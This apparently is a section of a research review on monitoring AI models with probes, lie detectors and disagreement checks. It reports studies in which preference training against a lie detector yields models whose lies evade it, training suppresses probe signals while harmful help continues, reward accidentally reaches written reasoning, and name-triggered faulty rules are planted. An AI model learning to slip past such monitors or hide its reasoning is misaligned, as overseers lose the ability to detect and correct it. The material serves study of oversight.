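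The researchers attribute the drop in hallucinations to the clearer signal, but they did not test that link separately. Qwen3-4B also had few hallucinations to reduce, so the evidence for a large effect comes from an old model that hallucinated in more than half of its answers.

The repair covers one kind of fault, claims that a document doesn't support. On separate questions about well-known subjects, the detector had an AUROC of 0.96 when the document matched the model's stored knowledge, 0.94 when it contradicted that knowledge, and 0.69 when there was no document. The detector had learned to check claims against a document, which is of limited use when the model's stored knowledge is wrong.

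Training that reduces hallucinations can make a monitor look worse, because a larger share of its alarms will be false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated answers and flags 10% of good ones. At Llama-2's original hallucination rate of 57%, about 91% of its alarms would be real. At the post-training rate of 13.3%, only 55% of the same detector's alarms would be. A rise in false alarms per real one after training therefore doesn't by itself show that the monitor has deteriorated.

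*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its own hallucinations. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system could choose among 32 samples. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model hallucinating less in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the response, and 13 came from the hallucinations that these retractions and corrections resolved. A service that used the trained model without the correction step would lose most of the benefit.

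### Fewer errors through shorter answers

A model can also make fewer errors by giving less detail. If a photograph shows a dog, a frisbee, a fence, a tree and a car, the description "a dog" contains no hallucination, but it leaves out four of the five objects.

In *SARGO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations in descriptions of photographs. Their reward compares the objects in a description with existing annotations of the objects in the picture, so the model can't earn the reward by changing its activations alone. To discourage omissions, the reward also depends on the share of annotated objects that the description mentions, and it falls if the text is much shorter or more repetitive than the original model's.

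The table shows what happened to Qwen3-VL-4B when they removed parts of the reward.

| | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60.8% | 74.2% |
| Full reward | 36.7% | 76.2% |
| No reward for coverage | 35.3% | 62.3% |
| No check on length and repetition | 6.8% | 58.0% |

The last version had by far the lowest hallucination rate, but its descriptions were extremely short and contained little useful information. Shortening responses like this would also lower the reading of any alarm that counts faults per response, so an operator has to measure how much correct content remains.

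The method also makes some use of disagreement within the model. For each word of a description, it compares the probability the model gives the word with and without the annotations in its prompt:

ρ = p(word | image, annotations) / p(word | image).

A high ratio means that the extra evidence supports the word. Training then gives such words more credit in good descriptions and less blame in bad ones. With the same reward but without this weighting, 46.4% of descriptions contained a hallucination and coverage was 71.5%, so the weighting improved both. But Li and colleagues used the ratio only to distribute a reward that came from outside the model. They did not reward agreement itself, so their results don't show what would happen if someone did.

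### Rewarding answers that pass a lie detector

Suppression becomes a risk when the reward depends on the alarm. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a plausible example in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Some people who rate a model's answers prefer pleasing lies because they don't recognise them as lies. A developer gives them a lie detector, and an expert reviews each answer it flags. The ratings then become training data.

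To test this, they built a collection of about 65,000 conversations. In one, a company's internal log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The collection includes one answer that admits the incident and one that denies it. They count an answer as a lie if the preceding context directly contradicts it.

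Their detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 5% of the conversations. A formula stood in for the human raters. It assigned a reward of 1 to a truthful answer, 2 to a lie that the detector missed and −1 to a lie that it caught. The chance of preferring the lie to the truth was

P = exp(R_lie) / ( exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth) ).

This gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%, though the paper states 5%.

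Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences in two ways. DPO, an offline preference training method, uses only the fixed pairs of answers. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, has the model write several answers to each question and scores them with a reward model trained on the same preferences. GPT-4o judged how many of the final answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

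| Training | Detector's detection rate | Deceptive answers afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online | 95% | 8% |
| Online | 57% | 93% |
| Offline | 82% | 15% |

With online training, the share of deceptive answers rose steeply once the detection rate fell below about 70% to 75%, and soon exceeded 85%. With offline training, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

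A model that lied indiscriminately would earn an average reward of 2(1 − d) − d, or 2 − 3d, where d is the detection rate. That exceeds the reward for telling the truth only if d is below one third. But online training produced mostly deceptive models at detection rates well above one third, so those models can't have been lying indiscriminately. Most of their lies were ones the detector missed. The detection rate measured on the dataset before training therefore no longer applied to the lies the trained models told.

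A penalty for moving away from the starting model also made a large difference. Online training maximises

J = R − β · KL,

where R is the reward, KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detection rate near 70%, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a detection rate near 90%, the penalty mattered much less. It probably helps only if the starting model is honest, and the Llama models in these experiments had already had training in honesty.

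Cundy and Gleave conclude that using a lie detector this way is safest with a detection rate above 90%, offline training, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, and separate monitors that are not used in training. Their detector caught about 68% of lies at a false alarm rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, so only the looser of these two thresholds meets the first condition. People usually prefer the stricter threshold for a runtime monitor because it limits false alarms, but using it in training risks producing a dishonest model.

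The study is limited as evidence about internal disagreement because its detector always read the activations of the original model as it processed the answers, never those of the model in training. The trained model could change the detector's output only through the text it wrote. The study therefore shows that training can produce lies that pass an activation-based detector, but it doesn't show whether training would stop a model's own activations from revealing its lies. It also used one dataset, simulated raters and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

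Many lies told by the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the alarm threshold but still well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lies but also raised more false alarms. The scores are worth recording, because a record of alarms alone would not show this difference.

### Updating the probe during training

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe reads the model in training directly, and its score is the only signal for what the model should change. With a single probe, the penalty is the average over tokens of

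max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score, positive for harmful or dishonest text. The penalty reaches zero once every score is −1 or lower. A second term limits how far the model's behaviour on ordinary requests may change.

The researchers applied this to two models that comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals and an early Mistral 7B that its developers never trained to refuse. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how much a reply helps with a harmful request.

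When they kept the probe fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the harm score stayed above 0.40. Training had suppressed the warning signal, but the model still gave harmful help. When they refitted the probe after each update to the model, the harm score fell substantially and general ability stayed close to its original level.

The less harmful replies were often not what a developer would want. At most 1% of them were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model took "bomb" as slang for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of the other replies, especially Mistral's, were broken text. The probe's score rewards the absence of harm but contains no information about what a good reply looks like.

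The results for honesty were better. The test pressures a model to contradict a belief it has stated elsewhere. Qwen3-14B's answers were honest in 47% of cases before training, 63% after training with one linear probe and 75% after training with several linear probes at each layer. The answers remained coherent after training. For example, when asked to argue that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the trained model answered that it did exist. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to pick the best version of each model and to measure its honesty.

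They then trained new probes from scratch. The new probes for harmfulness had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. Those for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The paper presents this as evidence against the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's view that developers should never train against the tools they use to inspect a model.

The result weakens an absolute rule, at least for models of this size and training this light. But new probes could also still detect harmfulness after training with the fixed probe, which had not improved the behaviour enough. A new probe that works shows that the information is still in the activations, but only testing the model's behaviour can show whether the fault is gone. The paper leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

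### Signals that training erases by accident

A monitor can lose its signal even if no reward ever depended on it. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measures how much a linear probe on a middle layer reveals about a model's errors in predicting tokens, beyond what the model's confidence already shows. The measure, ρ, is the rank correlation between the probe's score and the size of the error, after controlling for the model's highest token probability and the norm of the activation vector.

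That correction lowered the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.55 to 0.28. Across 13 models, it removed 58% of the correlation on average, and 60% in a later count with 14 models. More than half of what such a probe detects is therefore available from the output, which agrees with the earlier finding that operators should try the logit margin first.

The Pythia models allow a controlled comparison because their developers trained every size on almost the same data with almost the same recipe. In six configurations, ρ was between 0.21 and 0.38. In three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads it was about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection. The two models in this table have activation vectors of the same length:

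| | Pythia 1B, 16 layers | Pythia 1.4B, 24 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ after 256 training steps | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| ρ after 143,000 steps | 0.246 | 0.106 |
| ρ at the end, also controlling for a predictor on the last layer | 0.120 | 0.003 |
| Perplexity at the end (lower is better) | 20.6 | 18.4 |

Both models had the signal early on and lost it around step 16,000. The smaller model recovered it, but the larger one did not recover it permanently, even though it kept getting better at predicting text and ended up the better model. Carmichael trained a new probe at every checkpoint, so outdated probes didn't cause the signal to disappear. Using more flexible probes or probing other layers didn't recover it.

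The title overstates the evidence. Every Pythia model with 24 layers also had 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. It also can't explain why one model recovered. Outside the Pythia family, the training recipe seems to matter as much as the architecture. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and vectors of the same length, but ρ is 0.31 for Mistral and 0.09 for Llama.

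Losing the signal also seems to matter less in practice than the correlations suggest. Carmichael had the probe and a confidence score each flag 10% of tokens, then counted the errors that only the probe flagged. These made up 9.8% of all errors for Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept its signal, and 9.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost it. For GPT-2 the figure was 10.8%, but flagging tokens at random would have given 8.1%. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probe performed close to chance in three models, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. Carmichael's result is good evidence that ordinary training can erase an internal signal, but it gives little reason to think an operator would be much worse off without this one.

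Smaller amounts of training can also have an effect. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) compared hallucination detectors before and after fine-tuning that changes only a small number of added weights. Detectors based on the output's uncertainty improved in almost every setting, while linear probes improved in some and got worse in others. Developers often fine-tune models for customers this way, so a probe that passed its tests on the base model needs retesting on the customised one.

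### Reward that reaches the written reasoning

Training can also put accidental pressure on a model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result of a task, and developers who want to monitor the reasoning try to hide it from the reward system. If it is visible, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, even if its behaviour stays the same. A monitor that compares the reasoning with the answer would then find fewer conflicts.

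Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three disclosures by Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6 episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because it was unclear inside the company whether anyone meant to prevent it.

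Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, argues that these errors reduce confidence that the models' reasoning reveals an intention to misbehave. The disclosures establish that the pressure existed, but they don't measure its effect. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's, but that accidental exposure isn't the main cause. A model may not distinguish sharply between its reasoning and its answer, so rewards for a good-looking answer can also change how it reasons. If so, hiding the reasoning from the reward would reduce the pressure but not remove it.

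Exposure of this kind is fairly easy to find if somebody looks. Redwood suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward system receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ = 99.98%.

At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 1%. For rarer errors, a program could alter only the reasoning in many episodes and check whether the reward changes.

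Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning less informative. OpenAI measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, since a model with little control should find it harder to hide anything from a monitor. One open model with 7 billion parameters saw its control score fall more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones. Low control is reassuring only as long as models don't gain more of it, and it doesn't rule out the unprompted omissions seen in the experiments with hints.

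### Telling repair from suppression

The equation for the alarm rate has three unknowns: the share of wrong answers, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. To find out what training has changed, a developer has to measure each one separately, using tests that had no influence on training.

The most direct test is to draw a random sample of answers, flagged or not, and have someone check them without knowing which were flagged. In the example at the start of this section, 200 answers would contain about 2 errors after repair and 20 after suppression, which is enough to tell the two apart. Checking only the flagged answers would miss the errors that suppression hides among the rest.

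Probes can then show what happened to the signal. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used three kinds: probes used in training, held-out probes made beforehand from other data, and new probes made afterwards. They trained Gemma-3-1B to give less toxic replies by preferring the lowest-scoring of five sampled replies. The toxicity score came from either a text classifier or probes. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

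| Source of the score | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes that took part in training still worked afterwards, and toxicity fell, so this looks like repair. Surprisingly, the signal weakened most in the first row, where no probe took part. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences based on a probe favors keeping the features the probe reads. This explanation is speculative, since each row comes from a single training run of a very small model and the results are noisy. Still, the first row suggests that keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee they will keep working.

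The training method also matters. In a separate experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on toxic text raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. When Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score directly to the penalty, the share still rose to 35%. The training probes lost a little accuracy, and new probes recovered most of it.

Together, the tests separate most of the possibilities:

| What training did | Errors in a random sample | Original probe on known errors | New probe on known errors |
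| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired the fault | Fewer | Detects them | Detects them |
| Suppressed or shifted the signal | As many as before | Misses them | Detects them |
| Erased the signal | As many as before | Misses them | Misses them |
| Made the model say less | Fewer, with less correct content | Detects them | Detects them |

The second row covers both deliberate pressure on the probe and an accidental shift in the activations. The operator can tell these apart only from the training records, but the immediate remedy for both is to replace the probe. In the third row, a new probe won't help, and the operator needs a different channel.

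After a successful repair, the model makes few errors, so researchers have few known errors for testing the probe. They can give the model faulty answers that someone else wrote, but *PARALLAX* found that detectors often do better on such answers than on a model's own. The test may therefore overstate how well the probe would catch the errors that remain.

Held-out tests also become less reliable when developers use them to choose models. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms from a held-out probe, the probe has influenced the result even though no reward depended on it, so the developer needs a different monitor to check the chosen model. Redwood Research similarly warns that choosing the models that show the least cheating may favour cheating that is harder to notice.

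All of this assumes that someone can recognise an error in the random sample. When the question is whether a model has a hidden goal or privately suspects it is being tested, nobody can label the answers or check the descriptions from natural language autoencoders against the truth. The best available substitute may be to implant a known goal in a copy of the model, put the copy through the same training, and see whether a held-out probe still detects the lie when the copy denies having the goal. However, a goal that arose by itself might respond to training differently from an implanted one.

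## False alarms, late alarms and what to do when an alarm sounds

A monitor that still works after training may be of little use in service if it raises too many false alarms or warns too late for anyone to act. Both problems are easy to see in robots, where a wrong movement can break something within seconds and every unnecessary stop interrupts the work.

### Warnings from a robot's activations

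A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the black bowl in the drawer", and outputs the robot's next movement. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for early signs of failure in OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model of this kind. They ran it on five household tasks in a simulator, with 100 attempts per condition. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 attempts with normal images but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

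One experiment compared a probe with a disagreement monitor. The probe reads the activations at a middle layer and was trained to recognise the last steps before a failure. The disagreement monitor makes several slightly altered copies of the camera image, has the model choose a movement for each copy, and measures how much the movements vary. In failed attempts with a black rectangle in the camera image, the probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The disagreement monitor had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. One possible reason is that the rectangle was in every copy, so the model could choose the same wrong movement each time.

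The AUROC of 0.972 probably overstates how well the probe detects failures. The training and test attempts had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have recognised familiar episodes. Simple rules set the moment of failure, for example when the robot dropped an object or made no progress for 25 steps, and nobody checked the results by hand. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. When they changed the colours, the robot succeeded in all 100 attempts, so there were no failures to detect.

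Each threshold was set so that 5% of the steps in runs with normal images scored above it. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold, lasted three steps, and could not recur for the next five. Across two kinds of probe at three layers, false warnings were active during 2.6% to 4.9% of the steps. The figures imply that an attempt lasts about 380 steps, so the robot produced 3.3 to 6.1 false warnings per attempt. A person who had to respond to each one would intervene at least three times in a typical task.

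Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the model failed 43 of its 100 "clean" runs (those with normal images) in the main test. But these warnings came from the same runs that were used to set the thresholds, so new runs could produce more.

With the black rectangle, the best probe's warnings came 182 steps before the failure. The probe had learned to recognise only the last 20 steps, so many of the early warnings may have been false alarms in attempts that later failed for other reasons. A monitor that sounds at random would also give long notice of some failures in this way.

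The tests covered three responses to a warning: pausing, repeating the last movement, and ending the attempt. Mahato and Ren point out that none of them diagnoses the problem or completes the task. Repeating the last movement could make things worse if that movement was the mistake.

### Comparing a robot's plan with its movements

A disagreement monitor can do better when it has a clear statement of what should happen. Some robot models write a short plan before they move. A robot may write "pick up the soup" and then grasp the cream cheese, so that the plan is right but the movement doesn't carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, check for this conflict before the robot moves:

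1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It proposes ten sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each sequence.
4. GPT-4o compares images of the starting scene and the predicted outcome with the plan, and judges whether the outcome fulfils it.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

The table shows success rates for a model trained on the largest of their three datasets, with 50 attempts per task.

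| Test | Without the check | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

With the smallest dataset, success on new combinations fell from 18% to 16%. The test had only two tasks, so that difference is too small to mean much, but it illustrates that the check can't help if none of the ten proposals works.

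The success rates also depend on exact predictions, which were possible because the robot acted in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes. In effect, the robot had up to ten tries at each step and kept one that GPT-4o judged successful. A physical robot would have to predict outcomes with a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and prediction errors would cause both missed faults and false alarms.

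The check also measures each movement against the plan. In the familiar tasks, the plans were reliable and most failures came from the movements. But if the plan named the wrong object, the check would select a movement that carried out that mistake.

False alarms matter less here than for OpenVLA because if a good sequence is rejected, the robot usually just uses another one. The drawback is extra computation, which raised the average delay per step from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. A single judgement by GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds, although it ran in the background while the model worked on other candidates.

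### How early an alarm sounds

A system that compares proposals before acting still has time to choose another. Most monitors read a model while it is already producing its answer, and the usual measures of a monitor's quality don't show whether its alarms come in time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a test of alarm timing for failures that begin at an identifiable token, the onset. They use healthy responses to set a threshold that keeps the share of false alarms within a chosen limit, the false alarm budget. They then run the monitor on new responses and measure how many tokens before or after the onset the first alarm comes.

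They applied the test to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches its length limit, here 4,096 tokens. For each of 3,630 prompts, they sampled ten responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels in the test data. The table gives the median time of the first alarm with a false alarm budget of 5%.

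| Monitor | Apertus | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the activations | 172 tokens before | 137 before | 108 after |
| Share of recent tokens that repeat earlier ones | 230 after | 262 after | 301 after |
| Low uncertainty about the next token | 536 after | 964 after | 496 after |
| Response has reached the length limit | 3,276 after | 2,958 after | 3,688 after |

Every monitor in the table had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every model, including the last monitor, which sounds only when the loop has used up all the available space. The AUROC is so uninformative here because it uses only the highest score in each response, regardless of where it occurs. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping each response's highest score and either shuffling the scores or removing all the others. The AUROC stayed the same, but about 95% of alarms came before the onset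 with shuffled scores, compared with at most 2% when only the highest score was left.

Early warning is possible, but it depends on the model. On Apertus and Llama, the probe's first alarm came before the loop in 66% and 59% of the cases it flagged, compared with 25% and 34% for random alarms. On Mistral, the share was only 26%. On programming and medical questions, which the probes had not seen in training, the share fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

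A stricter false alarm budget can eliminate the advance warning. For one version of the Apertus probe, trained together with a small set of added weights in the layers below it, the median alarm came 214 tokens before the loop at a 5% budget, but 41 tokens after the loop had begun at 1%. The higher threshold excluded the weak early signs and left mainly the strong signal from the loop itself. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms should therefore measure the warning time again.

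Even at the looser budget, false alarms outnumber real ones because loops are uncommon. About 3.2% of Apertus's test responses contained a loop. At a 5% budget, 1,000 responses would produce 32 real alarms and about 48 false ones. Only about 21 of those 80 alarms would warn of a real loop before it began.

How much a late alarm matters depends on the failure. On Mistral, stopping 108 tokens into a loop would still avoid roughly 97% of the wasted text. The onset is the first token of the pattern, before a reader could see any repetition, so a slightly late alarm may still come before the problem is visible. But an alarm is much less useful 108 tokens after an agent deletes a file or a model starts giving dangerous instructions.

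These probes read a single channel. A disagreement monitor can also be late because it can't compare two verdicts until both exist. For example, one that compares a caption with a photograph has to wait for the caption. An operator can hold back the text until the comparison finishes, which prevents a wrong answer from reaching the user but makes every user wait.

### How ordinary anomaly detection performs

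Ordinary anomaly detection doesn't need two verdicts. Johnston and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that they had trained to use a faulty rule when the prompt contained certain names. They trained the detectors on easy questions with a few names that didn't trigger the faulty rule, then tested whether the detectors could recognise the rule on harder questions with new names.

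The table shows the best AUROC that any detector reached on four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring numbers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Populations of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Detection was easy on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task. The figures are also optimistic, since they come from picking the best detector for each task after seeing the results. Among detectors with access only to trusted examples, the best had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama.

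The detectors scored poorly on Llama for some topics, such as hemispheres and science, because the model had never learned to apply the faulty rule there, so there was nothing to detect. The model had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, so the detectors did miss it in those cases. The population test was unusually hard, however, because the right answer was "true" for all the easy examples and for none of the hard ones.

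Running several anomaly detectors together would probably help little. Scores based on distance from the average activations and scores based on the nearest trusted examples succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97 between their results across tasks and layers. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

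Anomaly detectors can detect a faulty method even when it gives the right answer. The strongest detector on Llama had an average AUROC of 0.81 on questions where the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer, and 0.77 where they differed. A monitor that compares the answer with a truth probe should raise no alarm when the answer is right. An operator who wants to know when a model has switched to an unreliable method would prefer the anomaly detector, but one who only wants to catch wrong answers would count many of its alarms as false.

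### Comparing with a second model

Another alternative is to compare the answer with the expectations of a different model. This can catch confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty misses. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They measure how much the answer surprises the second model by its perplexity:

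CMP = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p₂(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ),

where yₜ is the answer's token number t, T is the number of tokens, and p₂ is the probability the second model gives each one. In their example, Llama-3-8B states confidently that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the perplexity is high. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 1%, the perplexity is 100, while a probability of 50% gives 2.

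On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Among the selected results, checking OLMo-7B with Qwen2.5-7B gave the largest gain, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90.

The next table compares the score with other methods that need no labelled answers. It leaves out pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy. TriviaQA contains factual questions, used here without a supporting document, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

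| Average AUROC | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the second model whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity under the second model | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Have the second model answer, and compare | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Ten answers from the first model, compared by meaning | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Measuring perplexity takes little compute because the second model reads the answer in one pass and writes nothing. For long calculations, though, having that model solve the problem itself is far more accurate. When the answer is a single letter, as on MMLU, solving the problem takes about as much compute as reading the answer.

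In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 56% for OLMo-7B, so an operator who can run Qwen on every question might do better to use its answers. The method makes more sense when a small model handles most requests and passes the doubtful ones to a large model. Gorbett and Jana also suggest using the score to send answers to human reviewers or to ask the question again.

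The comparison fails when the second model is no better able to judge the answer than the first. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B differed in accuracy by one percentage point on TriviaQA. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers, the perplexity score had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty had 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. Wording may also contribute, because a correct answer can score badly if the second model would have phrased it differently.

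### Two speech recognisers

Shared errors are hard to infer from a disagreement rate, as speech recognition shows. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two separately trained recognisers on the same recordings and counted how often their transcripts differed. Word error is the average share of words that each recogniser got wrong.

| Recordings | Word error, first recogniser | Word error, second recogniser | Transcripts that differ |
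| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 7.9% | 7.1% | 66.9% |
| With gaps of noise | 17.3% | 11.9% | 95.3% |
| Accented | 5.7% | 7.2% | 40.8% |

Noise made the recognisers disagree more, whereas on accented speech they disagreed less than on clean speech. It is tempting to conclude that both recognisers misheard accented speakers in the same way, so that a monitor comparing them would miss those errors. But the accented recordings lasted about 3.5 seconds on average and the clean ones about 10, and a shorter recording offers fewer chances to differ. If differences occur at a constant rate per second, the clean recordings predict that

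1 − (1 − 0.669)^(3.5/10) = 32%

of the accented transcripts should differ. The actual share was 40.8%, so for their length the accented recordings caused more disagreement than the clean ones.

In a second collection, in which speakers from six language backgrounds read the same set of sentences, disagreement rose with the number of errors. The two recognisers' transcripts differed for 13.2% of the recordings by Hindi speakers, where both got about 2% of the words wrong, and for 62.7% of those by Vietnamese speakers, where they got 16% to 18% wrong.

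The recognisers almost certainly share some errors, but these figures don't show how many. That would require a count of the recordings for which both recognisers produced the same wrong transcript, which Sayed and colleagues don't report.

A monitor shouldn't sound an alarm at every difference, because it would then do so for two thirds of clean recordings. The error behind a difference may be a single unimportant word. A usable monitor would count the differing words, or check only the ones that matter, such as names and amounts.

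### Choosing a threshold by cost

A false alarm that triggers a second automatic check costs a fraction of a cent, while one that stops a robot or blocks a customer may cost far more. The right threshold therefore depends on what the alarm sets in motion. Gao writes the value of a monitor at threshold t as

b · R₁(t) − c · R₀(t) − C(t),

where R₁ is the detection rate, R₀ is the false alarm rate, b and c are the benefit of detections and the cost of false alarms, and C is the cost of running the monitor. Gao did not measure these costs, so the comparison below uses invented ones.

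Suppose a service answers 10,000 questions, 100 of them wrongly, and each wrong answer that reaches a user costs €50. The operator can choose between three responses to an alarm:

- Generating a second answer costs €0.10 and corrects 40% of wrong answers.
- Human review costs €3 and corrects 90%.
- Withholding the answer prevents all the harm, but costs €20 because the user gets no help.

The monitor has three possible thresholds. The lower rows show how much the operator saves compared with having no monitor.

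| | Loose | Middle | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Real alarms | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,980 | 297 | 20 |
| Saved by a second answer | €1,593 | €1,363 | €794 |
| Saved by human review | −€2,160 | €2,049 | €1,620 |
| Saved by withholding | −€36,900 | −€3,840 | €800 |

The best threshold is strict for withholding an answer, middle for human review and loose for a second answer. Loosening the threshold is worthwhile only if enough of the added alarms are real. The break-even share is 40% for withholding, 6.7% for human review and 0.5% for a second answer. The figure for human review is 6.7% because a review costs €3 and saves €45 on average when the answer is wrong. Moving from strict to middle adds 30 real alarms and 277 false ones, so about 10% of the added alarms are real, which is enough for human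 review but not for withholding. Moving from middle to loose adds alarms of which only 1.2% are real, which is enough only for a second answer.

The second answer looks cheap partly because the example assumes that it never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, however, rewriting a suspect step broke nearly as many answers as it corrected. If generating a second answer spoils 5% of the right answers, each false alarm costs another €2.50. The loose threshold then loses €3,357, and the strict one becomes the best of the three.

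Operators can also combine responses, as VALD does when it runs a test that needs little compute first and a more demanding one only on the images that fail. Suppose every alarm at the loose threshold triggers an automatic recheck that costs €0.10, keeps 80% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive 72 real alarms and 198 false ones, and the operator would save €2,223, more than with human review alone at any single threshold. If the recheck tends to repeat the monitor's mistakes, many more false alarms will reach reviewers and the gain will shrink.

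The best threshold also depends on the number of faults, because when faults are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, as with the rare attacks in the intrusion detection example. If better training cuts the wrong answers from 100 to 10, human review at the middle threshold loses about €600, while the strict threshold still saves about €110. An operator should therefore set the threshold again after a repair, even if the monitor works as before.

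Retraining a probe can lower its AUROC while improving its alarms. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Retraining it to do well at false alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for a 10% false alarm budget, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version for a 5% budget did much worse than the original probe, so the example shows only that AUROC and performance at a given threshold can move in opposite directions.

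False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task. On AgentDojo, a text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of the harmless cases overall, but in 14.3% of those involving the workplace chat service Slack. These rates are based on only two false alarms, both in Slack cases, so the exact values mean little. Still, an operator should check the false alarm rate separately for each kind of task, because a threshold that is acceptable on average may make the service unusable for one group of customers.
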